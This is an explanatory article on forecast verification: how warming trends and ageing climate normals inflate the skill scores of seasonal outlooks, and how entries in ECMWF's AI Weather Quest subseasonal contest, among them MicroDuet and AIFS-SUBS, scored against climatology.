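A seasonal outlook gives the probabilities that a coming three-month season will be colder than normal, near normal or warmer than normal. The US weather service's Climate Prediction Center measures each season against the years 1991 to 2020 (Thoman, 2025, *Alaska climate outlook briefing September 2025*). Each category covers a third of those years for the given place and season. Where forecasters have no reason to favour a category, they mark the map "equal chances", which the center's *Prognostic Discussion for Long-Lead Seasonal Outlooks* (2025) equates with the climatological probabilities of one third each.

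The boundaries stay fixed for ten years while the climate keeps warming. At the warming rate used earlier, 0.25 °C a decade, the 1991–2020 average is about 0.4 °C too low when it comes into use in 2021 and about 0.6 °C too low ten years later. The table shows how this affects the categories when individual seasons vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C.

| Year | Average too low by | Below normal | Near normal | Above normal | RPSS of issuing these probabilities |
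|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.39 °C | 11% | 27% | 62% | 0.29 |
| 2026 | 0.51 °C | 7% | 22% | 71% | 0.44 |
| 2031 | 0.64 °C | 4% | 17% | 79% | 0.59 |

*True probabilities of categories based on 1991–2020, assuming a bell curve and a steady trend.*

A forecaster who issues the probabilities in the table knows nothing about the coming season except the trend. Their skill still doubles in ten years because the baseline gets worse. The effect is weaker where seasons vary more. With a standard deviation of 1 °C, the same forecaster's skill in 2026 would be 0.14.

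### Eleven years of outlooks from one institute

The International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI), at Columbia University, began issuing near-global outlooks in October 1997. Its forecasters predicted sea surface temperatures, fed them into several atmospheric models, and adjusted the combined result by hand. *Verification of the First 11 Years of IRI's Seasonal Climate Forecasts* (Barnston, Li and colleagues, 2010) compares the outlooks with what happened through 2008. IRI based the forecast categories on 1961–90 data in the first years and on 1971–2000 data for most of the period.

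Over tropical land, the outlooks issued half a month before the season gave above-normal temperatures an average probability of 43 per cent and below-normal temperatures 23 per cent. The actual frequencies were 68 and 10 per cent. The forecasters had raised the probability of above-normal temperatures, but by less than a third of the necessary amount. In 15 per cent of the world's land grid squares, the median temperature of the eleven years was at or above the 95th percentile of 1971–2000, and in 1.5 per cent it was higher than the temperature of any of those thirty years.

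Even with this slight tilt, the tropical temperature outlooks scored well, with an RPSS of 0.17. Issuing the institute's average tropical forecast (23, 34 and 43 per cent) every time and everywhere would have scored about 0.20, given the frequencies that occurred. The comparison is rough because it pools all places and seasons, but it shows that a constant tilt could account for skill of this size. Issuing the actual frequencies every time would have scored about 0.36, though nobody knew them in advance.

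Barnston and colleagues used a second score to distinguish skill at predicting individual seasons from skill that came from the trend. The generalized ROC score, or GROC, measures how often the forecasts correctly ranked pairs of seasons that ended in different categories. Guessing gives 0.5. Raising the probability of warmth by the same amount in every forecast leaves the ranking unchanged, so it doesn't improve the score.

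| Outlooks at half a month's lead | RPSS | GROC |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, tropics | 0.174 | 0.619 |
| Temperature, outside the tropics | 0.064 | 0.522 |
| Precipitation, tropics | 0.011 | 0.562 |
| Precipitation, outside the tropics | 0.001 | 0.518 |

*Scores over land, 1997–2008, from Barnston and colleagues.*

Outside the tropics, the forecasters were barely better at telling warm seasons from cool ones than wet ones from dry ones, and did little better than guessing at either. Yet the temperature outlooks had an RPSS of 0.064, while the precipitation outlooks had one close to zero. Most of that gap must come from the temperature outlooks' lean towards warmth, since precipitation trends were weaker and varied in direction from place to place.

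In the tropics, the forecasters did have information about individual seasons, mainly from El Niño and La Niña. El Niño is a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific that alters weather across much of the world, and La Niña is its cold counterpart. Barnston and colleagues concluded that the warming trend had "rivaled" the El Niño cycle as a source of skill in the temperature forecasts, but did not give a percentage for either. The skill of the tropical temperature outlooks correlated at 0.80 with the state of the Pacific four months earlier, because El Niño added to the warming trend and made warm seasons easy to predict, while La Niña offset the trend.

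The under-forecasting had two causes. The models used fixed, outdated greenhouse gas concentrations, so they lost much of the warming signal after the first few months. The forecasters added some of it back by hand, but they also moved confident forecasts towards the climatological probability of one third, because the models had a record of overconfidence. These adjustments raised the skill of the forecasts from −0.019 to 0.011 for tropical precipitation, where the distribution was nearly stable. For tropical temperature, where the distribution had moved, the raw forecasts gave above-normal seasons an average probability of 48 per cent and had a skill of 0.188, which fell to 0.174 after adjustment.

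An earlier check of the 1997–2000 outlooks had already found too few forecasts of warmth. Forecasters responded by raising the probabilities of warmth, but not nearly enough. Barnston and colleagues thought the forecasters might have kept up with the warming better by consulting a simple average of the latest ten years.

### Recent scores

The centres have since replaced the forecasting systems that produced these results. A presentation published by the World Climate Research Programme compared the trends in 25 seasonal models with three observational records. Systems from about 2010 and earlier seriously underestimated warming, especially over land, and later ones had smaller errors. Workshop material hosted by ECMWF reports instead that almost all models considerably overestimate the warming trend, for reasons that remain unclear. A forecaster who fully trusted such a model would now give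 above-normal seasons too much probability.

The Climate Prediction Center publishes its results as a Heidke skill score, which counts how often the favoured category occurred. If c is the share of places where it did,

Heidke score = 100 × (c − 1/3)/(2/3).

A perfect map scores 100, guessing scores 0 on average, and a map that is wrong everywhere scores −50. In an example from the *November 2025 Climate Outlook Briefing* (2025) by ACCAP, an Alaskan climate centre, 68 per cent of the October 2025 temperature outlook was correct, for a score of 52.

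For May to July 2026, the Climate Prediction Center's *Contiguous U.S. Gridded Seasonal Verifications* give the temperature outlook a score of 50 over the 87 per cent of the area where it favoured a category, which means it was right in two thirds of that area. Including the area where it gave equal chances lowers the score to 43. The precipitation outlook favoured a category over only 41 per cent of the area and scored 17 there. In the previous year, the Center's July to September outlooks scored 52 for temperature and −41 for precipitation, and its August to October outlooks scored 72 and −9.

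The Heidke score makes it especially hard to tell whether high temperature scores, such as 50 to 72, reflect a good forecaster or an old baseline, because it ignores the forecast probabilities. A 40 per cent chance of warmth counts the same as a 90 per cent chance. In the warming example above, favouring "above normal" every time would be right 71 per cent of the time in 2026, for a score of 57. With the noisier seasons, it would still score 29.

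Forecasts that depart from climatology can also do worse than it. The Climate Prediction Center's *Alaska Seasonal Forecast Verification* gives the temperature outlook for April to June 2026 a score of −24 in the 47 per cent of Alaska where it favoured a category. The outlook was right in about 18 per cent of that area, compared with the third expected from guessing. Marking the whole state "equal chances" would have scored zero. The precipitation outlook for the same season scored 81. Neighbouring places share the same weather, so a map of one season contains few independent cases, and neither score is strong evidence of the forecasters' long-run skill.

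Livezey and Timofeyeva (2008) examined a longer record in *The First Decade of Long-Lead U.S. Seasonal Forecasts* and found that the skill of the US outlooks hardly varied with lead time out to a year, except in the cold season under a strong El Niño or La Niña. Information about the current state of the ocean and atmosphere becomes less useful as lead time grows, but a trend is almost as useful for forecasting next year as next month. Livezey and Timofeyeva attributed the constant part of the skill to long-term trends, almost entirely associated with climate change, and thought the forecasters could have made better use of those trends.

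Removing the trend before scoring gives a more direct test. Langvatn and Tjernström (2025), in *Assessing the impact of spatial scale and temporal trends*, correlated ECMWF forecasts issued each May for the following summer, from 1993 to 2024, with observed temperatures before and after subtracting a linear trend from both. Most of the correlation came from the trend in Europe, but less of it did in the Horn of Africa, and some remained after the subtraction at the grid square nearest Addis Ababa. The test covers one forecasting system and one starting month, and a straight line describes the trend only crudely.

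The forecasts also have skill beyond the trend. *Trends, Skill, and Sources of Skill in Initialized Climate Forecasts* (Tippett and Becker, 2024) found that a group of North American models predicted monthly global mean temperature from 1991 to 2024 better than the trend alone, mainly because of El Niño. *Evaluating seasonal forecast improvements over the past two decades* also reports significant gains in the tropics at three forecasting centres, alongside better forecasts of tropical sea temperatures. In August 2026 the trend and El Niño both favoured warmth over much of the United States. The Climate Prediction Center's *Prognostic Discussion for Long-Lead Seasonal Outlooks* (2026) gave a very strong El Niño a probability above 90 per cent and favoured a warm autumn in most of Alaska and across the western and central states.

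### The same error across places

An old average gives a false baseline because it mixes years with different climates, and mixing places with different climates has the same effect. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) demonstrates the second effect with an imaginary planet that has two small islands and unpredictable weather. The daily temperature on each island is a random draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +α on the warm island and −α on the cool one. The event to forecast is a temperature above zero.

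Let p be the chance of the event on the warm island, which makes it 1 − p on the cool one. The best any forecaster can do is to issue each island's own climatological probability, with an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) on both. An analyst who pools the islands finds that the event happened half the time and uses 0.5 as the baseline, which scores 0.25. The forecasts then appear to have a skill of

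1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)².

If the islands have the same climate, p is 0.5 and the skill is correctly zero. The skill rises to 0.15 when their means are half a standard deviation above and below zero, to 0.47 at one standard deviation, and to 0.91 at two, although the forecasters still know nothing about tomorrow's weather. Hamill and Juras found this rise in a simulation with 40,000 days per island and forecasts made of 100 random draws from the local climate. Two other common scores also rose.

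This formula is a special case of the earlier one for rare events, where skill equals the variance of the forecast probability divided by b(1 − b), and b is the base rate. That variance includes all variation in the probability, whether it reflects today's conditions or only the difference between two islands. The same arithmetic applies to two decades, one cool and one warm, so a forecaster who knows only which decade it is will beat the pooled frequency.

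Pooling can also give some places far more influence than others. In a second experiment, the event was a temperature above 2. The forecasts for one island had no skill, while those for the other had a correlation of 0.9 with the outcomes. Hamill and Juras scored them with the equitable threat score, which is the number of hits beyond those expected by chance, divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms minus the hits expected by chance. When both islands had equally variable weather, the scores were about 0 and 0.42, and the pooled score was 0.19. They then tripled the standard deviation on the second island, which made the event common there. That island's score rose to 0.53, and the pooled score rose to 0.50 because the second island now supplied more than 98 per cent of the hits.

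The effect is large in real forecasts too. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the contiguous United States. The threat score was about 0.415 when they pooled every grid point, but about 0.28 when they sorted the points into six groups by how often such rain falls there and averaged the groups' scores.

*Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification*, by Richling, Grieger and Rust, gives a formula for the weights. A group's contribution to the overall skill is its skill multiplied by its share of the cases and by the ratio of the baseline's error score in that group to the baseline's overall error score. The cases in which the baseline does worst therefore count most. In one of the paper's examples, the baseline's error score was 0.26 in one half of the data and 2.70 in the other. Halving the forecast's error in the first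 half raised the overall skill from 0.09 to only 0.13, while halving it in the second raised the overall skill to 0.51. An ageing average used as the baseline therefore gives extra weight to the warmest years. With squared error and the trend in the first table, the baseline's expected score in 2031 is 1.6 times its score in 2021, so skill in the later year counts 1.6 times as much.

Hamill and Juras recommend scoring groups with similar climates separately and, if one number is necessary, averaging the groups' skill scores weighted by group size. Giving each island its own baseline and then pooling the raw scores removes the false skill in the first example but leaves the uneven weights in the second. Hamill and Juras also propose defining the event relative to the local climate, such as exceeding a local percentile, so that it is equally common everywhere. Both recommendations have drawbacks.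 Small groups give noisy scores, and a farmer may care about 5 mm of rain whatever its local percentile. As a check, they advise analysts to run the climatological forecast through the scoring procedure and confirm that it gets a skill score of zero.

Seasonal outlooks use local categories, which prevent the island error as long as the climate is stable. But as the climate warms, the frequency of above-normal seasons depends on the local trend relative to the local variability, so a forecaster can again gain skill just by knowing which places are warming fastest.

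### Whether knowing the trend counts as skill

Risbey and colleagues distinguish forecast skill that comes from initial conditions (the state of the ocean and atmosphere at the start of the forecast) from skill that comes from forcing (influences such as greenhouse gases). Knowing the initial conditions narrows the forecast to a particular part of the range of likely outcomes. Forcing can shift the whole range without narrowing it. In another version of their artificial series, projections that included the warming trend but started from random conditions had no skill against past climatology at first, then gained it steadily over twenty years.

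Risbey and colleagues put "skill" in quotation marks when they discuss forecasts that start in today's climate. Such forecasts begin warmer than the average of the past three decades and so will almost always beat it. Murphy's principle is that the reference should be the most accurate naive method. Anyone can average the latest ten or fifteen years, so under this stricter standard a forecasting system deserves credit only for improving on that average.

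There is also a good case for scoring outlooks against the outdated average. Brier would have credited a forecaster just for recognising an unusually wet period. Accounting for the trend was also harder than it looks in hindsight. IRI's forecasters knew about global warming and had models to help them, yet they made less than a third of the necessary shift in the tropics. Many people also plan with the official normals, which Livezey and colleagues describe as a major input to design and planning decisions. Those people benefit from hearing that the next winter will probably be warmer than the normal.

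The disagreement is largely about what the user would do without the forecast. The fixed baseline correctly measures the forecast's benefit to a company that would otherwise size its heating supply from the official average. But it is misleading for a buyer choosing between two forecasting systems, because both get credit for the trend, which shrinks the difference between them. A baseline that includes the trend serves that buyer better. It is also a fairer test of forecasting ability, because information about the trend is very easy to obtain.

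The two kinds of skill can't be completely separated. Risbey and colleagues note that the climate's response to greenhouse gases depends partly on its current state. The trend also affects how forecasters should use El Niño and La Niña. Barnston and colleagues recall that in IRI's first years, statistics from past La Niñas led forecasters to raise the probabilities of below-normal temperatures, but above-normal seasons continued to predominate. The information about the Pacific was sound, but the statistics described departures from an older, cooler climate.

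### Replacing the thirty-year normal

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) recommends 30-year averages, and the United States and many other countries update theirs every ten years. Livezey and colleagues calculated how far a 30-year average differs from the true mean under a steady trend, and compared it with an average over the best window for each trend. They accepted a squared error of up to a quarter of the year-to-year variance.

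| Trend per year, in standard deviations | 30-year average, at end of record | 30-year average, ten years later | Best window, at end of record | Best window, ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 1.53 | 0.15 | 0.56 |

*Squared error of the estimated mean as a multiple of the year-to-year variance, for independent years, from Livezey and colleagues.*

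The 30-year average is as good as any other when the trend is weak. At a trend of 0.05 standard deviations a year (0.25 °C a decade in the example above), it is already beyond the limit in the last year of its own record, and no moving average stays within the limit for ten more years. For strong trends, Livezey and colleagues expected a fitted line to do better than a moving average, and their "hinge", which is flat until 1975 and slopes afterwards, to do best.

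A later test did not fully support this. *Performance of Alternative "Normals" for Tracking Climate Changes* (Wilks and Livezey, 2013) compared eleven alternatives with an annually updated 30-year average on US seasonal temperatures from 2006 to 2012, which had not been used to fit them. The average of the latest 15 years was the best single method overall, though the hinge did well in spring and summer. A hybrid, which used a hinge where the fitted trend was strong and the 15-year average elsewhere, balanced squared error and bias well. Seven years is a short test, and a different seven might have favoured a trend line. But the result agrees with the earlier calculation that windows of 5 to 15 years perform almost equally well for forecasting a single year, and it gives little reason to prefer an elaborate method to a simple recent average.

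Using a single national trend to update local temperature averages would be risky. According to Climate Central, a US climate-news organisation, the latest change in official normals, from 1981–2010 to 1991–2020, raised the contiguous US average for every season by 0.4 to 0.7 °F (0.2 to 0.4 °C). But in parts of the north-central region, the winter or spring normal fell by as much as 0.7 °F, so adding the national trend there would have moved the distribution the wrong way.

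Agencies have responded by publishing more than one normal. NOAA's *Understanding Climate Normals* describes the agency's first 15-year normals, issued alongside the 1991–2020 normals. NOAA's *Supplemental Monthly Temperature Normals* offers seven definitions of normal for each station and advises users to consider the whole range. Salient, a commercial forecaster, lets customers compute its skill against averages of 5, 10 or 30 years, or against a 40-year climatology with a linear trend. Customers can see how much the advertised skill falls when the baseline is up to date.

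International outlooks have been slower to change. WMO's *Global Seasonal Climate Update for July-August-September 2026* (2026) bases its precipitation categories on 1993–2009. The midpoint of that period is 25 years before the forecast season, so temperature categories based on the same years would lag by about 0.6 °C at the warming rate used here. The older period is probably used because forecasters compare each model with its own past forecasts to remove its biases, and an outlook that combines many models needs a period that all of them cover. Organisers who can choose the period can use a shorter, more recent one, as the AI Weather Quest, a live forecasting contest, does with its 20-year baseline.

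## Three- and four-week weather forecasts in a live contest against climatology

Forecasters have very little information for predicting the weather two to six weeks ahead, a range meteorologists call the "predictability desert". ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) explains that most of the information from the atmosphere's starting state is gone after about two weeks, while the slow influence of the ocean and land, which supports seasonal outlooks, is still weak. A single week also includes much of the chance variation that a three-month average smooths out.

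The remaining skill comes largely from a few slow patterns. One is the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a 30- to 60-day cycle of tropical cloud and wind that shifts rain and storms as it moves east. Another is a sudden stratospheric warming, in which the high-altitude winds circling the winter pole break down, often bringing cold to northern Europe in the following weeks. *AIFS-SUBS* (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026) notes that such events are rare, so the record holds few examples for training or testing a model. When no such pattern is active, climatology may be close to the best possible forecast.

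### The rules of the AI Weather Quest

ECMWF launched the AI Weather Quest in August 2025 to find out whether machine learning helps with forecasts three and four weeks ahead. Teams submit a global forecast every week, before the weather happens. This removes the main weakness of tests on past data, where developers can keep adjusting a model until it does well on the test years. The first year had four seasons of 13 weeks each.

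The forecasts cover temperature near the ground, rain and snow, and air pressure at sea level. The contest scores pressure everywhere but scores the other two only over land. Teams forecast the weekly average or total for days 19 to 25 (week three) and days 26 to 32 (week four), at points 1.5 degrees apart.

For each point and week, the organisers take the observed values from the preceding 20 years, on the target date and two and four days either side of it. They set the boundaries of five categories so that each holds a fifth of these 100 values. A team gives a probability for each category, and climatology gives 20 per cent to all five. Forecasts are scored with the ranked probability skill score (RPSS). *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) gives the calculation, which adds up the ranked probability score (RPS) over all places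 and weeks, with more weight for larger grid cells, and divides the total by climatology's.

Suppose a team expects a warm week and gives the categories, from coldest to warmest, probabilities of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent. The cumulative forecast is 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.70, against climatology's 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If the warmest category occurs, all four cumulative outcomes are 0. The forecast's RPS is 0.01 + 0.0625 + 0.2025 + 0.49 = 0.765, climatology's is 1.20, and the RPSS is 0.36. (The contest leaves out the division by the number of categories minus one, which cancels in the skill score.)

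| Category that occurs | Forecast's RPS | Climatology's RPS | RPSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coldest | 1.765 | 1.20 | −0.47 |
| Second | 0.965 | 0.60 | −0.61 |
| Middle | 0.465 | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| Fourth | 0.365 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Warmest | 0.765 | 1.20 | 0.36 |

If the team's probabilities are exactly right, its expected RPS is 0.735 and climatology's is 0.80, for a skill of 0.08. If the five categories are equally likely, the same forecast has a skill of −0.08. Its skill is zero when the true tilt towards warmth is half as large as the team forecast. Contest scores are therefore small even when the forecasts are good. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, a skill of 0.06 corresponds to a correlation of about one third between forecast and outcome.

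### Who beat climatology

Thirty-five teams took part in the first season, September to November 2025, and 37 in the second, December to February. Many skipped weeks or variables. *AI Weather Quest at mid-year* (Loegel, Talib and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 entries with complete forecasts in autumn and 18 in winter. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of these beat climatology in autumn and seven in winter, averaged over the three variables. A constant forecast of 20 per cent for every category would therefore have finished eighth in winter.

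The winter's seven teams, listed in ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed* (2026), included ECMWF's own team, two groups from Chinese weather services, and the winner, MicroEnsemble, whose members come from Microsoft and several universities. ECMWF (2026) reports that the number of successful teams and models kept growing over the first year.

MicroEnsemble's best model, MicroDuet, came first at both lead times in both seasons. It was also the only entry that significantly outscored ECMWF's physics-based model on all three variables. Models that learn only from past weather, without input from a physics-based forecast, significantly outscored ECMWF's model only for precipitation.

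In autumn, the precipitation forecasts from all six participating government centres, including ECMWF and NOAA, did worse than climatology even after the usual bias correction. Averaging the six models raised skill above zero. MicroDuet's skill was 0.06 to 0.07, which was twice that of the six-model average in week three and three times in week four.

ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026) shows the same weakness in winter. It compares the scores of ECMWF's physics-based model with those of LPM, an entry by Lu Peng of the Jiangsu Climate Center that came second for week-three forecasts and third for week-four forecasts.

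| Winter 2025/26 | LPM, week 3 | LPM, week 4 | ECMWF model, week 3 | ECMWF model, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.089 | 0.057 | 0.062 | 0.036 |
| Pressure | 0.047 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 0.020 |
| Precipitation | 0.065 | 0.046 | 0.013 | −0.005 |

*RPSS against climatology.*

LPM started from the same ECMWF ensemble and converted it into probabilities in two ways. The standard way is to count how many ensemble members fall below thresholds taken from the model's reforecasts, which are forecasts that the current model makes for past dates. If the model is always too wet, its thresholds are too wet as well, and the bias cancels. The other way is to count the members against thresholds from observed weather. Lu averaged the two results, first correcting temperature and pressure by subtracting the model's average error over the previous few weeks. Precipitation had no such correction,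 so the rise from 0.013 to 0.065 came entirely from the way of counting. The physics-based model's output evidently contained some information about rainfall that the standard conversion lost.

Thirteen weeks is a short test, so small differences in score between entries mean little. It is harder to attribute most entries' failure to beat a constant forecast to luck, and Loegel and colleagues conclude that surpassing climatology at this range "remains challenging".

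### Correcting a forecast with its own record

MicroDuet is based on a method that Guan and colleagues call probabilistic bias correction. It corrects the probabilities in five steps without changing the weather model.

The first step is to turn the ensemble into cumulative probabilities by counting the share of members below each category boundary. If 30 per cent of the members fall in the coldest fifth, the cumulative probability at the first boundary is 30 per cent.

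The second step, Debias++, compares the model's forecasts with what happened at the same place and time of year over the past 20 years. If the model gave the coldest fifth an average probability of 26 per cent and that category occurred 20 per cent of the time, the method subtracts the difference, which lowers a 30 per cent forecast to 24 per cent. The comparison covers dates within 14, 28 or 35 days of the target's calendar date, depending on which window would have given the best RPS over the last three years.

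The third step, Persistence++, starts again from the model's forecast and blends it with observations. For each place and each boundary k it fits the equation

Pₖ = β₀ + β₁Cₖ + β₂Oₖ + β₃O′ₖ + β₄Fₖ

where Fₖ is the model's cumulative probability. Oₖ is 1 if the latest fully observed week was below its own boundary and 0 if it was above, and O′ₖ is the same for a week roughly one lead time earlier. Cₖ is a climatology, the share of the past 20 years in which the weather on that calendar date was below the boundary. With made-up weights of 0.5 for climatology, 0.10 and 0.05 for the two observations and 0.35 for the model, a climatology of 0.17, a cold latest week and a milder earlier one, the coldest fifth gets

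0.5 × 0.17 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.29.

The fourth step repairs the rare cases in which cumulative probabilities decrease from one boundary to the next, which valid ones cannot do. The fifth step averages the two corrections, giving a final probability of 26.5 per cent for the coldest fifth.

Persistence++ resembles Murphy's combination of climatology and persistence, but adds a weather model. It chooses the weights that minimise the squared error at each boundary. The sum of those squared errors is the RPS, so the method is trained on the same score the contest uses. Where the model has been useless in the past, its weight shrinks and the forecast moves back towards climatology.

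Guan and colleagues tested the method on the years 2016 to 2024, retraining it each day on only the data available at the time. ECMWF's raw ensemble had negative skill scores for temperature and pressure and a score of 0.023 for precipitation. ECMWF's standard correction raised the temperature score to between 0.07 and 0.10 and the pressure score to between 0.06 and 0.11, but cut the precipitation score to almost zero, consistent with Lu's findings. The new method improved on the corrected temperature scores by 26 to 37 per cent and the corrected pressure scores by 16 to 32 per cent, and tripled the raw precipitation score. Its precipitation forecasts were better than those from the standard correction at 98 per cent of grid points.

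Persistence++ contributed more to the improvement than the other correction. Used alone, it significantly beat ECMWF's standard correction for everything except pressure in week four. The gain therefore comes partly from recent observations and a better climatology, and partly from making better use of the weather model's forecasts.

For the contest, the team also applied the method to PoET, a neural network that adjusts each member of ECMWF's ensemble. MicroDuet averages the corrected ECMWF and PoET forecasts for temperature, but uses only the corrected ECMWF ensemble for precipitation and only the corrected PoET for pressure. The team chose this combination using 2024 data, before the contest began.

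Five of the paper's thirteen authors declare that they work for Microsoft. Two others work at ECMWF, including Joshua Talib, one of the contest's organisers. The contest's forecasts and scores are public, so outsiders can check the ranking.

### A machine-learning model built for this range

ECMWF's own machine-learning entries are the main evidence on what a model can do here without a physics-based forecast. AIFS-SUBS is a neural network trained on past weather, mostly from 1979 onwards. It predicts tomorrow's atmosphere from today's and yesterday's, then uses each prediction as input for the next until it reaches week six. Random noise added inside the network makes each run different, and many runs form an ensemble. Schloer and colleagues lengthened the time step from six hours in the medium-range version to 24 hours, so that errors have fewer chances to build up, and added levels in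 the stratosphere.

The training data left out 2007 to 2011 so that those years could serve as a test. In that period the model matched ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from week two to week six, with smaller biases. It made useful predictions of the cloud component of the Madden–Julian Oscillation up to 33 days ahead, compared with 25 for the physics-based model. But the training data include years on both sides of the test period, so the model could have learned the climate of 2007 to 2011 from them, including the trend, a weakness the authors acknowledge.

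A version of the model entered the live contest as AIFSgaia. Schloer and colleagues analysed 29 weeks of its forecasts, from mid-August 2025 to mid-February 2026. Averaged over the three variables, it finished narrowly ahead of the physics-based model and first among models that use machine learning alone. The physics-based model was better for temperature, the two were level for pressure, and AIFSgaia was significantly better for precipitation in week three. AIFSgaia did worse than climatology in much of the deep tropics for temperature and in scattered land areas for precipitation.

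So the neural network and the physics-based model are roughly equal in skill, and a statistical correction of either one outperforms both. When Guan and colleagues applied their method to AIFS-SUBS forecasts for 2025, the forecasts' average skill doubled from 0.03. The network's clearest advantage is that it uses about 200 times less energy per forecast than the physics-based model, though the latter has a much finer grid. ECMWF announced on 4 December 2026 that it had begun running AIFS-SUBS experimentally in real time.

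### Skill in the tails

Forecasts in fifths put a record-breaking week in the same category as a merely warm one, so Guan and colleagues retrained their correction on twentieths and scored it on weeks above the 95th or below the 5th percentile. In week three, ECMWF's forecasts with the standard correction had a Brier skill of 0.07 for unusually warm weeks, and the new method raised it by 51 per cent, to about 0.11. For cold extremes and heavy precipitation, it raised skill from little or none to positive values.

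They also report large gains for floods, but that test covers only the weeks and regions in which a flood occurred, so it also rewards a forecaster who always leans towards heavy rain.

Salient, which sells forecasts, reports that its own model, GEM-2, remains skilful in the tails at longer lead times. Rauba and colleagues scored its forecasts from mid-2023 to August 2025 by quantile loss. They used the 95th percentile for daily maximum temperature, precipitation, wind and 500 hPa height, and the 5th percentile for daily minimum temperature. Skill was positive for every variable at all lead times up to 40 days, and higher than that of the ECMWF and NOAA ensembles. Cutting GEM-2 from 200 members to 52 made almost no difference.

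This result depends heavily on the baseline, which consists of 200 past weather sequences from the previous 50 years, all within three days of the same calendar date. Recent years are more likely to be chosen, to allow for a changing climate, but the size of that allowance depends on the weights. If they fell in a straight line to zero over the 50 years, the average year in the baseline would still be about 17 years old, compared with 10.5 in the contest. Rauba and colleagues say that they did not optimise the baseline and that the lead times at which skill disappears are only indicative. For temperature near the ground, skill disappears close to the end of GEM-2's 126-day range. Knowledge of the climate trend would help explain why skill lasts that long, although a model that kept the whole trend would still have skill at that point.

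Fahad and Singh (2026), who work at NASA and Western Kentucky University and have no evident commercial interest, report less encouraging results in *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting*. Their method, flow matching, trains a neural network to turn random fields step by step into plausible weather maps. They use it to generate 90 members from FIMr1p1, a four-member physics-based ensemble. Averaged over weeks one to four, the larger ensemble's CRPS was 32 per cent lower than the original's for precipitation and 34 per cent lower for temperature.

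These figures do not measure skill against climatology, and they partly reflect ensemble size. Replacing four uninformative members with 90 uninformative ones would by itself cut the CRPS by 19 per cent. Fahad and Singh recognise the problem and also compare ensembles of four members each, which gives gains of 22 and 26 per cent. Even then, part of the gain for temperature comes from ordinary bias correction.

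For extremes, Fahad and Singh do use a climatological baseline, the frequency of each extreme from 1999 to 2019. For weeks above the local 95th percentile, the new ensemble had positive Brier skill for temperature at every lead time. Its skill for precipitation was positive in week one and close to zero from week two to week four. The ensemble's spread was also too narrow, at 70 to 80 per cent of its typical error. Neither the ensemble nor the original model gave warning of the 2022 floods in Pakistan three or four weeks ahead. Fahad and Singh do not claim reliable probabilities for rare events.

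### How much of the temperature skill is trend

The contest's baseline moves forward with time, which makes it harder to beat than the fixed normals used for seasonal outlooks. But an average of the previous 20 years is still 10.5 years out of date, or about 0.26 °C too cold if the climate warms by 0.25 °C a decade. As with seasonal outlooks, correcting for the trend alone therefore gives some skill, and more where temperature varies less from week to week.

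| Standard deviation of weekly temperature | Chance of the warmest fifth | RPSS from the trend alone | Brier skill above the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 24% | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 1 °C | 28% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 °C | 38% | 0.14 | 0.05 |

*Calculated for a bell curve and a steady trend.*

In places with changeable weather the trend alone gives almost no skill, but where temperatures hardly vary it gives more than the best entries' global scores. If a third of the land fell in each row, the trend alone would give a skill of about 0.06, the same as ECMWF's physics-based model achieved for temperature in week three of the winter. The real mix is different, and many land areas warm faster than 0.25 °C a decade, so this calculation doesn't estimate the trend's true share of the skill, but it does show that the share could be large.

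The leading methods can use the trend. A physics-based model starts from today's warmer ocean, and the standard correction compares its output with reforecasts for cooler years. Persistence++ uses the trend more directly. Its climatology counts how often each of the past 20 years fell below a boundary drawn from the 20 years before it. In a steady climate, 80 per cent of weeks fall below the top boundary. With steady warming and a standard deviation of 1 °C, only 72 per cent do, and the method learns to predict that lower share.

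A few results bear on the question but don't settle it. PoET's temperature skill in 2024 was 0.16 to 0.19 before any further correction, about twice the average for ECMWF's corrected forecasts over 2016 to 2024. Because 2024 was the warmest year on record up to then, forecasts that leaned warm scored unusually well, but PoET is also a better system. AIFSgaia's negative skill in the deep tropics points the other way. Temperatures vary little there, so a system that had learned the warming trend should have beaten the baseline easily, unless the region happened to be cool that season.

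In the three main analyses of the contest, Guan, Talib and Schloer and their colleagues do not report how much of the temperature skill comes from the trend. Whether knowing the trend should count as skill is disputed, as it is for seasonal outlooks, but here the size of the trend's contribution is also unknown. Trends affect the precipitation and pressure scores less, because they are small compared with the week-to-week variation in those variables. MicroDuet's success with precipitation is therefore better evidence of real predictive ability at three and four weeks than any of the temperature scores.

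Other studies of the same range use older baselines. *QuantWeather* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) bases its precipitation categories on a fixed period, 2002 to 2021, whose midpoint is 14 to 15 years before a forecast for 2026. The age of the baseline probably matters little for precipitation. The midpoint of Fahad and Singh's 1999 to 2019 baseline is about 14 years before the middle of their test period, and they also apply it to temperature, for which they found lasting skill in the tail.

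The organisers could easily measure how much of the temperature skill comes from the trend by scoring an extra entry made only of the Persistence++ climatology, with no weather model and no recent observations, and subtracting its skill from every other entry's. Regional scores, which ECMWF plans to add in the contest's second year, would also help, because skill from the trend should be concentrated where temperatures vary least.

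## Record-breaking heat, which the baseline has never seen

A record lies outside the historical sample, so a climatological forecast made from that sample always gives it a probability of zero. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) therefore rejected climatology as a baseline in *Beyond the record* and measured skill against a physics-based ensemble instead.

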